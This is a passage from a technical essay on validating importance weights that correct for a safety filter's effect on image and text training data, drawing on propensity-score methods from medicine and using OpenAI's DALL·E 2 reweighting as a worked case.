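Statisticians also check first to keep the results from influencing the design. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, argues that researchers should hide all outcome data until they have finished designing a study. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the propensity model, perhaps without meaning to, until the treatment looks effective. In a US government study of breast cancer surgery that he describes, the analysts removed the survival data from the records of about 5,000 women. They listed about 20 characteristics that might have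 influenced the choice of operation, estimated propensity scores, and sorted the women into five groups by score. Within each group, they compared the characteristics of women who had had different operations. If a characteristic differed more than it would have in a randomised trial, they added terms to the model and checked again.

For a developer, the outcome is the behaviour of the trained model. Engineers who choose weights by looking at the pictures the model generates for the prompt "a ceo" will probably find weights that fix that prompt, but the prompt is then no longer a fair test. They should choose the weights from the data alone and save the prompts for testing the trained model. This rule is less strict than in medicine, because a developer can write new prompts and train again.

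### Balance tables

Medical studies usually report a balance table, which lists the average of each characteristic in the two groups and the gap between them. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation makes characteristics in different units comparable. When a developer compares weighted data with the target, this standardised mean difference is

d = (m_w − m_t) / √((s_w² + s_t²)/2),

where m is the average of a feature, s² is its variance, w stands for the weighted data and t for the target. For an attribute that an image either has or lacks, the average is its share p and the variance is p(1 − p).

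*Moving towards best practice when using inverse probability of treatment weighting* (Austin and Stuart, 2015) demonstrates the check on 9,107 heart attack patients, some of whom left hospital with a beta-blocker prescription. Before weighting, 18 of 24 characteristics differed by more than 0.1 between patients with and without the prescription. After weighting, the largest difference was 0.02. Many researchers skip this check. Austin and Stuart reviewed 29 medical studies from 2014 that used such weights. They found that 14 compared the groups after weighting, three examined the weights, and only two did both.

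Comparing the averages of single features is not enough, so Austin and Stuart also compared squares of features and products of pairs of features. The earlier beach example shows why products matter. The table uses absolute differences and the entropy balancing weights that matched gender and setting.

| Attribute | Target | No weights | Difference | Entropy balancing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
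| Women | 50% | 48.4% | 0.03 | 50% | 0 |
| Beach | 10% | 6.1% | 0.15 | 10% | 0 |
| Women at the beach | 5% | 1.6% | 0.19 | 2.8% | 0.11 |

If the table had only its first two rows, the weighted data would appear perfectly balanced. The value in the third row is barely above 0.1, the usual limit for acceptable balance, even though women at the beach have lost 44% of their share.

The limit of 0.1 is a convention. *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020) notes that researchers once accepted 0.2, and cites evidence that even 0.1 is too lenient to guarantee an unbiased estimate. *Measuring covariate balance in weighted propensity score analyses by the weighted z-difference* (2022) finds 0.1 too strict for small samples, where chance alone produces larger differences. *Double-adjustment in propensity score matching analysis* supports the limit somewhat. It tried 25 limits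 on simulated populations of 5,000 and found almost no further benefit from correcting differences below 0.1. But that study estimated a single treatment effect, and Austin and Stuart point out that the acceptable imbalance depends on how strongly a characteristic affects the outcome.

A more basic defect of the limit for training data is that it can miss the complete loss of a rare subject. If a subject with an original share p disappears, the standardised difference is √(2p/(1 − p)), which is below 0.1 whenever p is below about 0.5%. A dataset could lose every picture of wheelchairs, or of breastfeeding, and still pass. The shift that led OpenAI to reweight its data might also have passed. If "woman" appeared in 5% of the original captions, a 14% reduction in its frequency would give a difference of only 0.03. A developer should therefore also report each attribute's weighted share divided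 by its target share. This ratio is 0.56 for women at the beach and 0 for a subject that has disappeared, however rare it was.

Features with many possible values, such as a person's apparent age, need a comparison of the whole distribution. Suppose a third of the people in the original images are 10 years old, a third are 30 and a third are 50, and weighting changes these shares to 45%, 10% and 45%. The average age is still 30, so the standardised difference is zero. The variance is 1.35 times as large, well within the range of 0.5 to 2 that Rubin proposed in 2001. The middle group has lost 70% of its share, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.117, just above the limit of 0.1 that some researchers use.

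Linden (2026), in *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting*, found a subtler case in a study of 5,907 heart failure patients. The weights passed all three limits for a score that predicted each patient's medical costs, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.071. Adding squared terms to the propensity model reduced the statistic to 0.038, an improvement that an analyst who accepted any value below 0.1 would have missed. The estimated effect of the treatment programme hardly changed, but Linden warns against concluding that such imbalances are generally harmless.

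Small imbalances can also add up. In *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting*, Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2026) simulated medical records with 1,000 features, 100 of which influenced both treatment and outcome. After weighting, every standardised difference was well below 0.1, yet the estimated effect still had a large bias, especially in smaller samples. All 100 features shifted the estimate in the same direction. If 100 independent, equally important features each have a standardised difference of 0.02 in the same direction, their sum has a standardised difference of 0.2.

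Wyss and colleagues supplement balance tables with simulated treatments that have no effect by design. An analysis that still finds an effect has not controlled for the patients' characteristics. A developer could run a similar test by simulating a filter that keeps each original image with a probability equal to its estimated keep rate. The developer would then run the entire reweighting procedure on the remaining images and compare the result with the original data. Because the correct weights are known, the test reveals errors in the procedure, but not patterns that the estimated keep rates missed.

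Trimming can also improve a balance table simply by changing the target population. In *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures*, weighting left a standardised difference of 0.27, with weights as large as 505. Restricting the propensity scores to between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the largest difference to 0.08, but the comparison then covered a narrower range of patients.

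Where captions or other labels already exist, a balance table takes one pass over the data. Other attributes require a labelled sample from each dataset. If a subject appears in 0.1% of images, each sample needs roughly 100,000 images to measure that share to within about 10% of its value, so another classifier would usually have to do most of the labelling.

### Features the classifier never received

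*Objective study validity diagnostics* recommends reporting the largest standardised difference across all observed variables, including those not in the propensity model. The analysts in the breast cancer study also checked characteristics left out of their model.

OpenAI's caption test follows the same principle. OpenAI reports that counting its chosen words across hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes, so counting several thousand words and word pairs would probably have taken little extra time.

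Captions are not a fully independent test of weights based on CLIP. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, so its embedding probably represents what captions often mention, such as a beach, better than what they seldom mention, such as skin tone or body shape. A developer could also check the weighted data with an embedding from a model trained without text, the website each image came from, or human labels on a sample.

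The loss that an older image generator assigns to each image could also be used to check the weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the weighted distribution of a model's scores with their distribution in a sample from the target. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong or that the features miss something. A match doesn't validate the weights or the features, because different mistakes can leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

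For any feature, the developer should look at the size of the gap, not its statistical significance. Austin and Stuart advise against significance tests for balance, partly because the analyst wants to know about the dataset at hand, not the larger population it came from.

### Testing with a second classifier

A second classifier can search for differences that nobody listed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the basic method, which needs one change for weighted data:

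1. Divide both the target sample and the retained data into a training part and a test part.
2. Draw equal numbers of images from the two datasets within each part, choosing retained images with probability proportional to their weights.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell the two sources apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.

If the distributions are the same, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n test images, or half a percentage point for 10,000. The order of the steps matters because an image with a large weight can be drawn many times, and copies in both the training and test sets would let the classifier score well by memorising them.

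Particle physicists check simulated collisions against real ones by testing whether a classifier can tell them apart. Rogozhnikov (2016), in *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees*, gives an example with 11 variables. Weights based on two of them nearly removed the differences in those two but increased the differences in seven of the other nine. A classifier could still easily tell the weighted datasets apart.

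With filtered data, a perfect score of 50% should not be the goal, because the removed images are absent from the weighted data whatever the weights. The safety filter itself can serve as the classifier, labelling every image it would remove "original" and every other image "weighted". If the filter removes 5% of the data, it correctly labels 5% of the original images and all of the weighted ones, for an accuracy of 52.5% that no weights can change.

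Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give the general rule:

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions assign to any set of examples. The removed images make up 5% of the original data and none of the weighted data, so TV is at least 0.05. If every weight equals S divided by a keep rate, TV is exactly 0.05, because each retained image then counts at least as much as it did in the original data. The same is true with no weights. The best possible classifier therefore performs equally well with good weights and with none, as the beach example illustrates.

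| Weights | Accuracy with only gender and setting | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Entropy balancing on gender and setting | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Gender by setting | 50.0% | 52.5% |

Entropy balancing matched both averages by giving too much weight to men at the beach and too little to men elsewhere. This made the weighted data slightly easier to distinguish from the original than the unweighted data was.

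The developer should therefore run the test twice. A classifier given only the attributes users care about should score close to 50%. A powerful classifier given whole images should score at least 52.5%, or about 52% in the earlier example where the target excludes the violations the filter caught. If the second classifier scores 50%, it was probably too weak or had too little data. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns that accuracy near 50% is common and does not measure agreement. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that the result depends on the choice of classifier.

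The more worrying explanation is that the weighted data contain close substitutes for everything the filter removed, including the violations. In the earlier example, 100 missed violations, each with a weight of 95, again made up 1% of the data. A classifier that recognises violations as a category would find the same share of them in both datasets and detect no difference.

The images that the classifier labels most confidently are often more informative than its accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use these predictions to locate the differences between two datasets. People can check whether the 200 images with the highest probability of "original" are violations or harmless images that the weights failed to replace. Once the embeddings exist, the test takes little more computing than training one small classifier, although a classifier for whole images needs more.

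### The weighted share of unsafe content

Because well-balanced weights can still bring back violations, the developer needs a separate check for unsafe content. Medical research has no standard equivalent.

The quantity to estimate is the weighted share of violations,

Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if image i violates the policy and 0 otherwise. The simplest method is to draw images with probability proportional to their weights and have people label them. The share of draws that show violations is then an unbiased estimate.

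In the example with 100 missed violations, an ordinary random sample of 5,000 images would probably contain none of them. In 5,000 weighted draws, about 50 would show violations, from about 39 different images because some would be drawn more than once. People need to label a repeated image only once, but its label counts each time the image is drawn.

A low limit on violations requires a large sample. If the developer allows at most 0.1% violations, a sample of 5,000 images can confirm this with 95% confidence only if it contains no more than one violation. If labellers wrongly flag one harmless image in 1,000, their mistakes alone would reach the limit, so a second person should review every flagged image. At ten seconds per image, labelling 5,000 images takes about 14 hours, plus the time for second reviews.

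The filter's own scores cannot replace human labels, because the filter has already classified every retained image as safe. A different safety classifier could help choose images for review. But reviewing a sample cannot prove that a dataset is free of a particular kind of material. No share of child abuse images is acceptable, so the developer has to search all of the data for them.

### Features that nobody measured

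A sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the weights could be if the features omit something that influenced the filter. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits the influence of an unmeasured feature u with a number Λ:

1/Λ ≤ odds(keep | φ, u) / odds(keep | φ) ≤ Λ.

A Λ of 1 means that u makes no difference. Rosenbaum's bounds instead limit the ratio of the odds for two units with the same measured features. *A First Course in Causal Inference* covers these bounds in a chapter on matched studies.

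The developer can choose a realistic Λ by hiding a feature it has. Suppose the features in the beach example record the setting but not gender. The keep rate is 57.5% (odds of 1.35) for all beach images, 85% (odds of 5.67) for men at the beach, and 30% (odds of 0.43) for women at the beach. Λ would have to be at least 5.67/1.35 = 4.2 to allow for this difference.

Weights based on φ restore a hidden group to its own keep rate divided by the keep rate for φ. With Λ = 4, the possible results are:

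| Keep rate given the features | Possible keep rate of a hidden group | Share of its original frequency after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% to 99% | 87% to 104% |
| 50% | 20% to 80% | 40% to 160% |
| 5% | 1.3% to 17% | 26% to 348% |

Unmeasured features therefore have little effect on the mix among images that the filter nearly always keeps, but they can badly distort it among images the filter usually removes. These ranges take seconds to calculate and are worth publishing for each important subject.

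Medical studies can often reduce the analysis to one number. *Family history of diabetes and glycemic progression*, for example, reports how much of both the exposure and the outcome an unmeasured factor would have to explain to reduce the estimated association to zero. Training has no single estimate to test this way, so a developer has to report a range for each subject.

The model also applies only to groups of images, because a fixed filter's odds for a single image are zero or infinite, and no finite Λ can bound them. If the developer suspects a particular feature, it can measure that feature's effect directly in the removed data, without the model.

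### A reporting table

Careful checks are of little use to outsiders unless they are published. Rubin recalls that the balance tables from the breast cancer study did not appear in the final report. The table below would fit on one page, and its last column shows what OpenAI reported for DALL·E 2.

| Item to report | Warning sign | DALL·E 2 post |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Includes violations | Original data, including violations |
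| Overall keep rate, S | – | About 95% |
| Reweighting classifier and features | Detailed enough to reproduce the filter | Linear probe on a small CLIP model |
| Balance on named attributes | Weighted share far from target share | Figures for two caption words; improvement on most words checked |
| Balance on combinations of attributes | Same | Not reported |
| Held-out features | Worse balance than on the classifier's own features | Captions, for a handful of words |
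| Two-sample test with chosen attributes | Accuracy well above 50% | Not reported |
| Two-sample test with whole images | Accuracy below 1 − S/2 (52.5%) | Not reported |
| Weighted share of violations | Above the developer's limit | Not reported |
| Sensitivity to unmeasured features | Wide range for an important subject | Not reported |
| Mean weight | Well below 1 | Not reported |
| Minimum weight | Below S | Not reported |
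| Largest weight, and any cap | A few images dominate a subject | Not reported |
| Calibration, overall and by group | Predicted and actual shares differ | Not reported |
| Effective sample size by group | Too few examples of a subject | Not reported |

OpenAI could have filled in several of the missing rows with a single pass over its weights. Measuring the share of violations would have required human labels, but the company already had people labelling violent and sexual images to train its filters.

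## Training on the weighted data and checking the model

Accurate weights correct the average training loss, but they may not change what a large network learns, because training proceeds in noisy steps and can end with a network that fits every example regardless of its weight.

### Multiplying the loss or repeating examples

A developer can apply a weight of 2 by doubling an example's loss or by resampling, which means drawing the example twice as often and leaving its loss unchanged. Resampling with fractional weights requires a random draw. An image with a weight of 1.9 appears once in each pass over the data and has a 90% chance of appearing a second time.

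Both methods give the same gradient on average (the gradient determines how each training step changes the model). They differ in noise, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. In the earlier example, 100 of the 960,400 retained documents were about sexual health, each with a weight of 96. With loss weighting, nine out of ten random batches of 1,000 documents would contain none of them. When one appeared, it would carry about 9% of the batch's total weight. With resampling, a typical batch would contain about ten of these documents, each with the usual loss.

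*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) works out the difference between resampling and loss weights. A group that makes up a share a of the target and a share f of the retained data contributes to the average squared gradient in proportion to a with resampling and to a²/f with loss weights. The second is a/f times the first, and a/f is the group's weight. For sexual health, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.96. If all documents have gradients of about the same size, loss weights raise the total from 1 to 1.94, the same factor by which they reduced the effective sample size.

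This noise can drive training away from the best solution. In an example from An and colleagues, a model with one parameter can settle at either of two points. The better point depends on a group that makes up 60% of the target but only 10% of the data, so that group gets a weight of 6. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, training with loss weights left the better point within a few steps and ended at the worse one, while training with resampling stayed at the better point. Under their stability conditions, the learning rate limit in this example is 2 with resampling. With loss weights, it is 2 divided by the weight, or about 0.02 for a weight of 96. The example uses one data point per step, and larger batches would raise the limit.

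Resampling also did better on real data. In one test, a small network predicted which of a bank's customers would open a deposit account, using records of 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. Its average c-statistic over ten runs was 0.928 without weights, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.952 with resampling.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found that the size of the gradient varied more between batches with loss weights than with equivalent resampling. When they trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, the variance was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with resampling. The model learned Romanian faster with resampling, although both methods reached the same loss given enough training. But when the researchers paired Romanian with French and repeated the Romanian sentences heavily, the model overfitted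 them before it had finished learning French.

Their remedy is to resample heavily in the first half of training and return to the natural proportions in the second. This raised translation scores for the rarest languages by 3.1 points and lowered those for the most common by 0.2, compared with using natural proportions throughout. The schedule is risky for a developer correcting for a filter, because ending on unweighted data would probably pull the model's output back towards the filtered mix.

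It is also easy to weaken loss weights by capping them unintentionally. Many developers use gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients, and batches with heavily weighted documents are the most likely to trigger it. Choi and colleagues suggest normalising the weights within each batch if noise becomes a problem, though it didn't in their experiments. Dividing by the batch average also acts as a cap, because no weight can then exceed the number of examples in the batch. In a batch of 16, a weight of 96 would fall to about 14.

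### An experiment with faces

Choi and colleagues, whose method OpenAI adapted, provide the most direct evidence that a classifier's weights can change a generator's output. They used about 135,000 photos from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces labelled by gender and other attributes. They split the photos into a biased set, in which 90% or 80% of the faces were women, and a reference set with equal numbers of women and men. A neural network learned to tell the two sets apart without seeing the gender labels, and its odds became the weights. When women make up 90% of the biased set, the correct weights are 0.56 for women and 5 for men.

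They then trained BigGAN, an image generator, on both sets together, with a weight of 1 for every reference photo. A separate classifier with 98% accuracy counted the women and men among the generated faces. They measured bias as the distance between the gender mix of these faces and that of the reference set. The table gives the average reduction in bias over four sizes of reference set, from a tenth of the size of the biased set to the same size.

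| Biased set | Reduction in bias, compared with no weights |
|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% |
| 80% women | 23.9% |
| Uneven mix of gender and hair colour | 32.5% |

Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also warn that weighting may reduce variety in other respects, because the generator learns the rarer group from fewer photos.

A developer that has filtered its data for safety cannot copy this set-up, because the method assumes that the two sets overlap and a safety filter can break that assumption. The assumption was safe for CelebA because the researchers had changed only how many photos of each group they included.

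The researchers could also train on the reference set. When the two sets are the same size, adding the reference photos lowers women's share from 90% to 70% before any weighting. A developer's reference set is the original data, including the violent and sexual images it wants to keep out of training, so the developer could add only the harmless images that reviewers recover from the removed data. The experiment also didn't test extreme weights, since a weight of 5 is far below 96.

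### Do weights wear off?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photos of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photos a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weights no longer had a clear effect. They trained nine networks with each weighting and took a majority vote on each photo's label. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of training, 78% agreed. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached similar conclusions.

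The effect fades because a large network can fit every training photo almost perfectly. Multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 256 still gives nearly zero, so the same solution is close to ideal for any set of weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that if a straight line can separate two classes, weights change how quickly a linear classifier reaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable, and the weights do affect the final boundary.

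Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the proof to very wide networks and to weights that change during training. They found that penalising large parameters preserves the effect of the weights only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. Their results assume that training continues until the network converges.

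Repeating examples doesn't solve this problem, because a second copy of a photo doesn't move the final boundary. Removing photos does have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed many photos of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weights meant to compensate did not correct this. Of their experiments, this one most resembles reweighting after a safety filter.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as a classifier becomes more confident, so the examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate training regardless of their weights. A loss that shrinks more slowly kept the weights effective and raised test accuracy by up to 9% compared with weighted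 cross-entropy. Stopping training early also helped. The new loss is hard to use for a language model, which relies on cross-entropy to match its probabilities to the data.

### Why generators may respond differently

A classifier can be certain about every cat and every dog at once, but a generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among everything it might produce. Suppose a generator without prompts memorises its training set and produces example i with probability pᵢ. Minimising the weighted loss

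−Σ wᵢ log pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1,

gives pᵢ = wᵢ/Σwⱼ. Even after perfect memorisation, an example with twice the weight appears twice as often.

Prompts weaken this argument. If a caption occurs only once, the model can learn to reproduce its image at any weight. The weights still matter when many images share a caption. Suppose the caption "a ceo" comes with 80 images of men at weight 1 and 10 images of women at weight 2. An ideal model would then draw women 20% of the time instead of 11%.

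The effect of the weights also depends on the length of training. Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, so the loss stays well above zero. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the results with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to stabilise, whereas developers typically stop after three or four. But resampling repeats a document with a weight of 96 that many times in a single pass. The model may fit the document completely long before the pass ends, and further repetitions then change it very little, so the largest weights are the most likely to lose their effect.

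Recent work on language models uses loss weights for other purposes. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes an experiment on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general knowledge as mathematics, in which only the weighting rule varied. Under an automatic rule, the ratio settled between 1:2 and 1:3, and performance was about as good as with a fixed ratio of 1:2. This rule gives more weight to the subject with the lower loss. *DataFlex* (2026) describes another method, which also improved performance but gives more weight to examples with a higher loss. Better average performance therefore does not show that weights have restored a particular distribution.

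*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) applies density ratios to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The weights vary with the amount of noise. Noise makes two datasets harder to tell apart, so the ratios move closer to one and the extreme weights shrink. This could help with filtered data, but the clean images would still have the gaps the filter left.

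### Memorisation

Giving an image a weight of 96 is similar to repeating it 96 times in the training data, and OpenAI had good reason to worry about repetition. It generated images for 50,000 prompts from its training data and found a few hundred near-exact copies of training images. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. A model trained on the remaining images produced no copies in the same test, and people slightly preferred its output.

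Reweighting can undo deduplication if the steps are done in the wrong order. Suppose the original data contain 50 versions of the clock and deduplication leaves one in the retained data. A reweighting classifier that compares the two sets would treat the other 49 as if the safety filter had removed them, and give the remaining version a very large weight. The developer should remove duplicates from the original data first, then filter, then calculate weights.

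Repetition also brings diminishing returns. In *No Safe Dose*, repeating the unsafe training images about nine times raised unsafe output only slightly more than repeating them about four times. If the same is true of harmless images, a weight of 96 would add much less than 96 different images, but would still increase the risk of copying. Multiplying the loss instead shows the model each image only once per pass, but with a gradient 96 times as large. The studies above don't compare how much copying the two methods cause.

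A random test like OpenAI's would probably miss the documents most at risk. Of 50,000 documents drawn at random from the sexual-health example, only about five would have a weight of 96. If the developer instead made the 50,000 draws in proportion to the weights, about 500 would be of documents with that weight, covering on average 99 of the 100. The developer can then give the model the beginning of each document and check whether it reproduces the rest. Comparing the results with those for similar documents that have ordinary weights would show how much of the copying is due to the weights.

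### Comparing three small models

The most informative test is to train three small models with the same settings and number of steps: one on the original data, one on the retained data and one on the weighted retained data. The developer removes illegal material before training any of them and never releases the model trained on the original data. If the target leaves out violations, that model is only an approximate benchmark.

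Suppose that for the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data draws women 40% of the time, the model trained on filtered data 10%, and the model trained on filtered and weighted data 31%. Filtering lowered the figure by 30 points, and weighting recovered 21 of them, or 70%. The developer would repeat this for the other attributes it cares about, including combinations. It would also compare the three models on general ability, copying, and unsafe output in response to prompts that ask for it.

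Small models are a reasonable way to choose between sets of weights. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that small and large language models rank data mixtures in much the same order. Small models are less reliable for predicting memorisation and whether the weights will lose their effect, since a larger network can fit more of its data.

Each model needs several training runs because results vary with the random seed. Choi and colleagues' error bars come from ten sets of 10,000 images per model, so they don't include this variation. Wang and colleagues used a better design, training every version with ten seeds and comparing runs that shared a seed.

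The number of runs limits how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the share of women varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table gives the smallest difference between two models that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Runs of each model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points |
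| 17 | 2.0 points |

Generating more images hardly helps, because at 10,000 images per run, sampling adds only about half a percentage point of variation. Three runs would easily reveal a fall like the one from 50% to 26% in women's share of the earlier beach images. Detecting a fall from 50% to 48%, similar to the shift in DALL·E 2's captions, would take about 17 runs. If three runs show no significant difference between the weighted and original models, the weighting may still have left a gap of several points.

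Small changes in unsafe output are even harder to detect. In the beach example, the gender-by-setting weights raised violations from 0.032% to 0.087% of the data. *No Safe Dose* suggests this would add about 0.25 percentage points of unsafe output. Detecting that increase would take more than 300,000 images from each model, even with no variation between runs, so the developer still has to measure the weighted share of violations in the data.

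A more sensitive test measures each model's loss on harmless images that the filter removed. The test uses the same images for all three models, so differences in image difficulty largely cancel out. If weighting works, the weighted model should have a lower loss on these images than the model trained without weighting.

Apart from its caption count, OpenAI tested its weights only by fine-tuning a model it had already trained on filtered data. This test favours the weights, because in the classifier experiments weights had their strongest effect early in training. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weights rather than the extra training. Two more runs would help answer these questions, one fine-tuning the same model for just as long without weights and one applying the weights from the start.
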